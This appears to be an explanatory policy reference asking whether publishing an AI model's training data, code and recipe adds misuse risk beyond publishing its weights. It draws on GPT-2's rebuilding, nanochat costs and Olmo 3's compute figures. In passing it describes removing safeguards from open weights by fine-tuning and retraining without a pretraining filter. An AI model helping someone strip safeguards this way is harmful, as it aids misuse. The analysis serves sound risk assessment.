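# Whether Releasing a Full AI Training Pipeline Adds Misuse Risk Beyond Releasing the Weights

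## What a full pipeline release contains and how added risk is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their developers keep the models on company servers and sell access. Other developers publish a model for anyone to download, and a smaller group also publishes the text it learned from and the code and settings used to train it. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether publishing a model helps those who intend harm. The narrower question here is whether also publishing the text, code and settings makes misuse easier or more likely for someone who can already download the model.

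### From corpus to weights

Developers begin with a corpus, the body of text on which they train the model. (For other kinds of model, the corpus may consist of images, or of protein or DNA sequences.) The corpus of a general-purpose language model contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text comes from the web. Before training, developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, decide how much code, science and ordinary prose to include, and sometimes remove a whole subject. Removing documents on a hazardous subject before training, so that the model never learns it, is called pretraining data filtering.

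Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token would have scored slightly higher. After many repetitions across the training corpus, the weights hold what the model has learned, and a file of them is enough to run or modify the model. Developers also save copies of the weights partway through, called checkpoints, to recover from crashes and for later study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If both findings are right, the best way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of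 the corpus.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Refusals of dangerous requests come mostly from post-training. Fine-tuning is any further training of existing weights on a smaller dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

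The recipe is the set of choices that define a training run, including the data mixture, the order of stages, the settings and the filters. The recipe, corpus and code together form the training pipeline. Developing a recipe takes a good deal of money. Published training costs usually refer to final-run compute, the computing needed to train the released model once. Development compute is the computing used beforehand for experiments, failed runs and comparisons, and its main product is the recipe.

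### Open weights and open pipelines

A developer can publish any part of the pipeline without the others. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), described openness as a spectrum. A developer can release weights, code, training data and documentation through different channels and under different restrictions. It may give weights only to vetted researchers, or release components in stages so that problems at one stage show up before the next. It may describe its training data in a data sheet without publishing the data. It may also publish a pretrained model but keep the consumer product built on it closed.

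An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but its training data and full recipe are not public. Examples include Meta's Llama 3.1 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and recipe. Fully open models are much rarer, and among the best known are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit.

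The code lets an outsider see how the training program works and, given the hardware, run it again. The corpus lets them search the training text, filter it differently, or train an unrelated model on it. Checkpoints let them resume training from an intermediate point, and the recipe spares them most of the trial and error. Researchers have legitimate uses for all of these. For example, they need the corpus to learn whether a model amplifies the biases of its training text and to check whether a test's questions were in it.

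However, the weights alone already let people do a great deal. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented machines without the developer seeing what they ask it. They can fine-tune it for purposes the developer never considered. They can also pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. The NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institution RAND, said in an interview that her team had found it trivial and cheap to remove the developer's safeguards from open-weight models.

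### Marginal risk, and a different baseline

Harm done with an open model may not be caused by its openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own ends.) The paper gives an example from biology. One group of researchers showed that open language models give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and another pointed out that the same information is on the internet. Both were right, but they disagreed about the danger because they used different baselines for comparison.

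The framework has six steps. They are easiest to follow through one of its two worked examples, which covers sexual images of real people made without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who the misusers are and what resources they have. Here they are individuals or loosely coordinated groups who make images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People used Photoshop for this long before, and a single Telegram bot running older techniques had produced over 100,000 such images.
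3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several of them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares such a model, people with no expertise can use it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not generally feasible, though a crackdown on models tailored for the purpose is.
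6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models carry sturdy safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was considerable. They judged it low for their other case, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but they made that judgement in February 2024 about the models available then. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. This did not make those studies wrong, but none of them could establish an increase in risk without further work.

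US agencies adopted the approach. The NTIA organised its report around marginal risk, with broad support from the companies and civil society groups that commented. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse also calls for attention to marginal risk, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the effects of withholding open weights.

None of this work settles whether releasing a full pipeline adds risk, because it separates models by whether their weights are released. Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are available, even if its code and data are not. The five properties they find distinctive of open models are broader access, easier customisation, local use, the inability to recall a released model, and the inability to monitor its use. All five follow from releasing the weights, so their analysis would not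 distinguish a fully open model from an open-weight one.

Their framework does allow for other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and the change needed here is small. The NTIA had already gone part of the way: one of its conditions for counting a risk as marginal is that it arises over and above models whose weights are already widely available. The comparison for a pipeline release goes one step further and sets the world in which a model's weights are public against the world in which its data, code and recipe are public too:

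added risk = risk(weights + data + code + recipe) − risk(weights alone)

Sexual images weighed heavily under the original baseline. Under the new one, the added risk of people making them is close to zero, because people make them by fine-tuning weights and don't need anyone else's training set. Any harm that the weights alone make possible, however grave, doesn't count as added risk.

The second term also has to cover every open model in circulation, including those whose makers filtered nothing, because a misuser can use any developer's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that leading open-weight systems now perform about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. When a developer publishes the pipeline of a modest model, better open models are therefore already available.

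The difference could even be negative. Casper and colleagues argue that openness about research, methods and evaluations, not only weights, will be key to managing the risks of open-weight models. If defenders learn more from a published pipeline than misusers do, the release lowers risk on balance, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

A small added risk does not make a release safe. The NTIA made the same point about weights when it said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The baseline is also poorly known, which makes any figure from this subtraction uncertain. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation approaches suited to such models. One family met all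 four, and most met none. If developers seldom test what a misuser could do with the weights, they will struggle to estimate how much risk the pipeline adds.

### What code and data add separately

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, come closest to examining the parts of a pipeline one by one. They start from the premise that a component may be available without being accessible. A person may download an enormous model but lack the machines to run it, or obtain the code but not understand it. They sort these obstacles into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and skill) and utility (whether the component does what the person needs), and then list benefits and risks for each component.

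A malicious actor can use released training code to rebuild components of the system, and detailed technical papers carry the same risk. But published code is often hard to reuse. It is largely unrunnable if it depends on software libraries that only the developer has, and old code can be too convoluted for outsiders to follow. Clean, well-documented code is easier to reuse, both for scientists and for people who would misuse it.

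Data carries a different risk, which need not involve a model. Datasets can contain harmful and illegal material, as well as private or copyrighted material whose exposure harms the people it describes or belongs to. A released corpus can also be reused well beyond the model it came with, and storage is a weak barrier to reuse. The Pile, a public text corpus of 1,346 gigabytes, is relatively easy to host, according to Solaiman and colleagues, and has been used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's first LLaMA.

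They do not rank these risks against the risk of the weights or estimate the size of any of them. Their list shows that code and data have risks of their own. Whether those risks remain after the subtraction above depends on what a misuser would have had to spend without the released code and data.

### Pricing the routes to a harmful model

The device for comparing cases from here on is this reference's own, and it is deliberately crude. Someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose can get it by several routes, and each route has a cost:

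cost of a route = compute + data + skill

Compute means the hardware, bought or rented; data means the work of finding, cleaning and preparing what the model will learn from; and skill means people who can get the model working. For a particular harmful capability, *C* is the smallest total of these resources needed to reach it when only the weights are public. Publishing the pipeline closes no existing route, so the smallest total needed afterwards, *C′*, cannot be higher than *C*. The release adds misuse risk only if *C′* is lower than *C*, or if it opens a route where none existed.

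It follows that a pipeline can make one route much cheaper and add nothing, provided that some other route was cheaper still. Suppose that retraining a model from nothing costs $10 million and that a published recipe halves this. If fine-tuning a downloaded model to the same end costs $1,000, the saving of $5 million is of no interest to a misuser. (These are invented figures.)

The three barriers can't readily be combined into a single total. A wealthy government may have easy access to compute and a capable hobbyist may already have the skill, so the comparison has to be made for a given kind of misuser, much as Kapoor and colleagues require in their first step. Skill matters even when the weights are free. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, though highly motivated malicious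 actors remain a concern.

Published estimates suggest that training a large model costs far more than buying the hardware to run one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or about $6 million at February 2024 rental rates. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a later and far larger model, cost at least $200,000 to buy if the weights are stored at reduced precision and $300,000 if not. That is a thirtieth to a twentieth of the cost of training the Llama 2 models, and renting the processors would cost much less. Smaller models cost even less to run, and some versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 run on a personal computer. These prices are dated, and they compare buying with renting, but the gap is too large for either problem to close it.

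| Route | Compute | Data | Skill | What the pipeline changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use or fine-tune the released weights | Low | Little or none | Moderate | Nothing, or very little |
| Use or fine-tune another developer's open weights | Low | Little or none | Moderate | Nothing, or very little |
| Build a comparable model from nothing | Very high, with development compute on top | A whole corpus | High | Turns this route into a retraining |
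| Retrain the released model without its filter | High: one full final run | Corpus supplied, missing subject to restore | Fairly high | Supplies the recipe and most of the data |
| Train a specialised model | Depends on its size | Smaller corpus, perhaps supplied | Fairly high | May supply data, code and settings |
| Take hazardous material from the corpus | Almost none | Supplied | Low to moderate | Creates the route, unless the material is as easy to find elsewhere |

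The last three rows list the ways a pipeline release could matter. The first applies when a developer has filtered a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data. The released weights then lack that knowledge, but a misuser with the pipeline and enough computing power could repeat the run with the subject put back. This is worth the expense only if there is no cheaper way to get the same knowledge. The misuser could instead download another developer's unfiltered model of similar ability, or fine-tune the filtered weights. How well fine-tuning works depends on the weights' tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard in them.

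Someone interested in a single domain does not need a general assistant and may be able to train a much smaller, specialised model on a much smaller corpus. Such a model needs less compute, so data and skill make up a larger share of what training requires, and a pipeline release supplies both.

The third way requires no training: if a public corpus contains material that is dangerous or illegal to hold, a person can copy it directly. The baseline is what that person could find through a search engine or a library, so the pipeline adds risk to the extent that the corpus gathers scattered material or keeps material that other sites have since deleted.

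### The compute objection

The natural reply to such worries is that computing power, not know-how, limits misusers. A person without millions of dollars' worth of computing cannot carry out a large model's training recipe, however clearly it is written. A government can pay for the training run, but it can also pay engineers to design one and collect text from the same public web, and published papers already describe much of the method. Both also have the weights, and the NTIA found that customising a released model typically takes significantly less technical knowledge, money and computing than training a new one. On this argument, a recipe helps only a misuser who can pay for a full training run, cannot hire people to plan it, and wants something that no downloadable model will provide even after fine-tuning, and it is hard to think of anyone who fits that description.

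The objection may well be getting stronger for frontier models. The NTIA expected the gap between the resources needed to customise a model and those needed to train one to keep widening. It cited a think-tank report's estimate that, if trends continued, training a frontier model could need 1,000 times as much computing as training GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Where its premises hold, this argument seems to me to answer most of the worry, but they do not hold everywhere. It assumes that some set of public weights already contains what the misuser wants, and a developer who filters the corpus is trying to prevent that. It also assumes a large training run, which a specialised model may not need. It does not address the person who only wants to read the corpus. Finally, it treats compute and know-how as separate requirements, although they overlap, because development compute is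 used for experiments and a published recipe gives away their results. Someone with the recipe needs compute for one run, but not for all the failures that came before it. How much this saves depends on how much of the recipe a competent outsider could have worked out unaided.

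## GPT-2: withheld in 2019, rebuilt by outsiders

In 2019 several outside groups tried to work out the unpublished recipe for GPT-2, a model OpenAI had announced on 14 February. OpenAI had trained the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

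### The staged release

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

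OpenAI then released the model one size at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the releases as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Between releases, OpenAI and four partner institutions studied how convincing the text was, how easily software could detect it and how extremists might use it. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could by then train a system about as capable.

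### Rebuilding without the data or the code

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He had never before used a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, or a TPU, Google's processor for training such networks. Google's free research programme lent him a cluster of TPUs for about a week, and he believed this cluster was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used.

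Leahy had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper, including how OpenAI had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and how it had joined separate documents into one stream of text. He also used a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) because the usual one needed more memory than he had. He planned to publish his weights on 1 July but changed his mind after talking with other researchers, as Solaiman and colleagues reported later that year.

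Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish theirs, in August. OpenAI had revealed that its corpus came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but little about how it cleaned them. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, describe how they built a substitute:

1. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and collected every link with more than three upvotes.
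2. They discarded videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text, and removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.
3. They extracted the text of the remaining pages and kept only the English.
4. They looked for near-duplicates by comparing five-word fragments across documents, and deleted those that were too similar.
5. They dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent.

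They published this corpus too, under the name OpenWebText. They adapted their training code from Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news. Grover's developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had published its codebase. The students changed the training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of the settings. They split text into tokens with the encoder that OpenAI had released alongside its small models.

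Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. The students reported perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) similar to GPT-2's on most test datasets. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI about details of its method, without success.

Gokaslan and Cohen published their model because they thought OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and they had just replicated it as students with no experience of language modelling. They argued that defenders needed a large language model, since these were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, and that many other people could replicate GPT-2 too. That month OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had already trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

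### What the withholding bought

A public model of the same size and similar quality appeared about six months after the announcement. The missing data and code can't account for all of that delay, because OpenAI was also withholding the weights. Had it published them in February, nobody who only wanted to use GPT-2 would have needed to train it. The case therefore doesn't directly measure the risk that releasing the pipeline adds beyond releasing the weights. It does show that outsiders could build a comparable model from scratch with only a few months of student labour and $50,000 of computing.

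Besides OpenAI's paper, the students had Grover's training code, somebody else's software for scraping Reddit links, and OpenAI's own token encoder, so their work doesn't show that a prose description was enough. Another developer had in effect published most of the missing pipeline. Withholding code protects a model only until someone releases code that does the same job, so the baseline has to include other developers' pipelines as well as their weights.

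Neither Leahy nor the Brown students had worked on large language models before, so the result is hard to attribute to rare expertise. They had programming skill, spare time and an extraordinary amount of free TPU time. This supports the compute objection, since the machines were the one thing they could not have supplied themselves. GPT-2 was also small. Google gave students a $50,000 training run, but it is hard to imagine it giving them one that cost millions.

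Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and expected the staged release to affect mainly the lower two. They concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the larger models whether or not OpenAI released them. By the time OpenAI published the full model, it had seen people discuss spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse, though watching public forums would not reveal a government's activities. One of its partners, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. To do this, a group would need the weights and some of its own propaganda, but not OpenAI's dataset or training code.

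### The price of GPT-2 since 2019

Nobody with harmful aims needs GPT-2 today, because far better weights are free to download. The cost of training an equivalent model is still informative, because hobbyists and researchers have kept training models to the same standard with public recipes.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a public repository with everything needed to train a small chatbot. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) calculates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 TPUs for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. This is close to the Brown students' estimate for their own version. He aims to match GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure drawn from 22 tests, using a single server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, describes the project's starting point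 in October 2025, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, gives the record as of 14 March 2026.

| Date | Model | Hardware | Hours | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, full size | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | About $43,000 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 | About 12 | About $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | About 3 | About $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 1.65 | About $40 |

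Karpathy attributes the fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. Between 2019 and January 2026, the hourly rent fell from $256 to $24, a factor of about 11, and the training time fell from 168 hours to about 3, a factor of about 55. The two machines' peak speeds, as stated by their manufacturers, are within about a factor of two of each other, so the lower rent is mostly a hardware gain and the shorter run mostly reflects better recipes, including data and code. As a rough split, hardware cut the cost about tenfold and recipes about fiftyfold, though either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

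The fall since October 2025 is easier to explain. The machine and its assumed hourly price stayed the same, so the whole sevenfold saving in five months came from a better recipe. Part of it came from switching to a different training dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, which cut the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in early March. But Karpathy had begun with a plain design and took most of his improvements from another public project, so part of the sevenfold gain came from adding techniques to nanochat that other people already knew.

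### What goes into a recipe

That other project is the NanoGPT speed run, an open contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, again on eight H100s, until its prediction error reaches a fixed target. Just as the contest was starting, Willison (2024) noted that Karpathy's earlier code could train a model of this size in 90 minutes for $20 on eight of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed the contest's records from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the run from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes on the same hardware. At $24 an hour, the cost fell from $18 to less than 60 cents.

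METR also classified where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Most of the gain came from published research that any competent outsider could have read, but an outsider would have needed experiments to learn which techniques worked together.

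In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of that work. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, which METR valued at very roughly $2,500. At that rate, doubling the speed of a run that costs less than a dollar would take about 70 improvements, 1,100 hours and $175,000. Anyone who downloads the code gets the results of such work for free. The estimate is shaky because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's guesses about how long past contributions took.

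A misuser could try having AI agents do the tuning instead. METR also tested this and found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups, but were better value than human labour only at budgets of up to about $3,000. Agents based on older models mistook random variation for progress. More capable models have come out since July, so agents may already be a better substitute for a published recipe than METR found.

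### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

GPT-2 is one small model, and researchers have also tried to measure algorithmic efficiency, the saving in compute from better methods, across the whole field. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs an amount of compute *C* to reach some level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with

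*C* / *f*(*C*)

then *f*(*C*) is the gain, and a gain of 10 means that a tenth of the compute is enough. One can also hold compute fixed and ask how much capability improves, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does alongside the first measure. For a misuser who wants one particular capability, the saving in compute is what counts.

Estimates of how quickly language-model training becomes more efficient differ widely. One much-cited study from 2024 found that it became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds that rate to three. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small Transformer, alone and in combination, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that other innovations added less than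 another tenfold. The total gain would then be less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

They attribute most of the gap to scale. Transformers replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM, and in their experiments the advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one, and to about 77 times when extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times. None of the models they trained had more than 29 million parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolated far beyond what they measured.

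Even for GPT-2, estimates of the total improvement differ widely. METR cites one analyst who put the speed-up since 2019 at 707 times on fixed hardware, and another who put the fall in cost at about 75 times. These are different quantities, and both analysts agree that the arithmetic needed for training has become about 1.6 to 1.7 times more efficient each year. Because annual gains compound, a gain of 1.5 times a year cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability about eightfold after five years, while a gain of 3 times a year cuts it more than 200-fold.

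### How recipes erode the compute barrier

Even by the lowest of these estimates, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a training recipe can lower the compute barrier that the objection relies on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments trying to detect dangerous training runs must either monitor more of the world's computing as hardware and algorithms improve, or monitor a large share from the start.

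A single pipeline release accounts for only a small part of this. If a good public recipe already exists, a new one lowers a misuser's costs only to the extent that it is better, and publishing last year's methods may not lower them at all. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones, which is somewhat reassuring about misuse by individuals but less so about misuse by states.

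Not all improvements carry over from one model to another. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models failed on larger ones, and that some speed-run techniques did not help nanochat. Others do carry over, such as the Muon optimiser, which was invented for the speed run and later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese open-weight models.

Public recipes have therefore made it much cheaper to train a model to a given capability, but the saving matters to a misuser only if they can afford the remaining cost. For GPT-2, that cost is now about $40. A modern fully open model such as Olmo 3 costs far more to train, so even a large percentage saving can leave a sum that few misusers could pay.

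## Olmo 3: what a public recipe saves and what it leaves to pay

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. Its researchers later published how much computing time went into the models, including experiments. Few developers publish either, so Olmo 3 makes it possible to work out how much of the computing time behind a modern model a public recipe saves.

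### What Ai2 published

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. At each size, Ai2 trained a base model in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens of harder material such as mathematics and code, and a short stage on very long documents. It then made an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Preference training came next, teaching the model to favour the better of two answers, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

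According to Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, the data release covers all of these stages. For pretraining, Ai2 published both Dolma 3, a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the 5.9-trillion-token mix it drew from that pool. The mix is more useful to anyone repeating the run, because with only the pool, they would have to decide which documents to use, in what proportions and how often to repeat them. Ai2 also published its code for training and evaluating models, cleaning and deduplicating text, and removing test questions from the data. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), also lists training logs and all the intermediate checkpoints.

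Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by a member of the team, explains that Ai2's post-training for the Instruct and Think models used answers from other developers' leading open and closed models, a technique called distillation. In preference training for the Think models, the better answers came from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the worse ones from a tiny model in the same family. Anyone who downloads the data gets these answers without running the models.

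### Other fully open models

Several other developers publish pipelines, but they don't all publish the same parts. A dash in the table means the descriptions used here don't mention that part.

| Release | Largest model (parameters) | Training data | Code | Checkpoints and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, November 2025) | 32 billion | Every stage, plus the source pools | Training, data processing, evaluation | Checkpoints from every stage, logs |
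| Marin (Stanford, 2025) | 32 billion | Public | Public | — |
| Apertus (Swiss AI, 2025) | 70 billion | Public | Public | — |
| K2-V2 (LLM360, December 2025) | 70 billion | Pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning | Training, evaluation | At least one pretraining checkpoint |
| K2 Horizon (IFM, September 2026) | 375 billion | Pretraining data and the pipelines that built it | Training, evaluation, infrastructure | Checkpoints from every stage, logs |
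| Olmicro (Ai2, November 2026) | 2.7 billion | Public | Public | 1,707 checkpoints |
| Nemotron Nano (Nvidia), for contrast | 9 billion | A Nemotron post-training dataset | — | — |

The entries for Marin and Apertus rely on Ai2, which counts both as fully open because their data, code and weights are public. Ai2 doesn't itemise them further. Ettinger and colleagues class Nemotron Nano as open-weight, although Nvidia has published post-training data under the Nemotron name, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The K2-V2 entry follows LLM360's model card, *K2-V2*, which links to a separate dataset for each of three stages.

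K2 Horizon shows why a claim of full openness needs checking. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a university in Abu Dhabi, launched it on 3 September 2026. That day the UAE's state news agency, WAM, reported that all six models came with their training data (*MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon*, 2026). A day later, Cornelißen wrote that the promised data were still missing (*K2 Horizon*, 2026). IFM's model card for one version, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, listed the data or recipe, the training code and the checkpoints as coming later. By mid-November, Xing listed all of these as part of the release (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). For about two months, then, K2 Horizon may have been closer to an open-weight model than to a fully open one.

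Each of these releases becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 with what Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) called a turn-key recipe. Its Instruct version scores 0.9% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 trained for longer and released in December, scores 78.1%. The older model does not reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the difference, but the newer recipe was still a real advance. It was not unique for long. The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) is dated 2 December, twelve days after the Olmo 3 announcement, and K2-V2's Instruct version scores 70.3% on the same test.

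### Where the computing time went

To measure the environmental footprint of Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026) counted the GPU-hours used for the whole model family, including those that led to no released model. The total was 8.34 million hours on Nvidia H100s. The final runs, for both sizes and all variants, took 1.49 million hours, and development took the other 6.85 million, or 82.2%.

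| Stage | Final runs (H100-hours) | Development (H100-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

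In an earlier count, some of the same researchers found that development made up about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in a modern pipeline, each of which needs its own experiments. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. The pattern therefore extends beyond a nonprofit that does a lot of research.

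In mid-training and data mixing, Ai2 spent 39 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of the final runs. Those experiments cost about $4.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use. Much of what the experiments produced is a dataset that anyone can now download, so for someone repeating this stage, the released data saves more money than the training code does.

The total excludes 4.87 million hours on AMD MI250X processors in the Frontier supercomputer, which Ai2 used to generate synthetic training data and remove prompts that were too easy to teach the model anything. These hours are not comparable with H100-hours, because the count treats each half of an MI250X as a separate processor. Someone repeating the training would need almost none of them, because the release includes the resulting data.

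The release also gives away the results of 6.85 million H100-hours of development, worth about $13.7 million at the same rate. Few outsiders would have had to spend that much. Ai2 was developing two sizes and several variants and trying to outperform existing models, while a misuser could settle for one adequate model. Ettinger and colleagues also note that they worked out the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one. The rebuilding of GPT-2 showed that outsiders can sometimes reach a similar result with far fewer experiments than the original developer. However, the $13.7 million doesn't include salaries, and the Olmo 3 report lists more than 60 authors.

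Some experiments are still necessary even with a recipe. For post-training, Ai2 had to try several learning rates and other settings because it could not predict which would suit a given base model. Someone who repeats the run exactly can copy the settings that worked, but changing the corpus produces a different base model, so they may have to search for settings again.

### The price of a full retraining

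Suppose that someone wants only the 32-billion-parameter Think model and already has the data, code and settings. Morrison and colleagues list 1,120,912 H100-hours for everything up to and including supervised fine-tuning, and 96,561 for the rest of post-training:

1,120,912 + 96,561 = 1,217,473 H100-hours

1,217,473 × $2 ≈ $2.4 million

The run would take more than 17 years on one server with eight H100s, so a misuser would have to rent hundreds of linked GPUs for months. An hourly price doesn't reflect how hard it might be to find a provider willing to supply them. The price is also uncertain, but at $3 per GPU-hour, the rate Karpathy assumed for nanochat, the run would cost $3.7 million.

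Ettinger and colleagues arrive at $2.75 million by a different method. They report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, and they charge for all 1,024 GPUs in Ai2's cluster throughout:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The difference is about 159,000 GPU-hours, or $318,000. Applying the same method to the length of each stage shows where it comes from.

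| Stage | Whole cluster for the reported days | Hours listed by Morrison and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (44.5 days) | 1,094,000 | 1,050,000 | 43,000 |
| Mid-training and long documents (2.5 days) | 61,000 | 53,000 | 9,000 |
| Post-training (9 days) | 221,000 | 115,000 | 107,000 |
| Total (56 days) | 1,376,000 | 1,217,000 | 159,000 |

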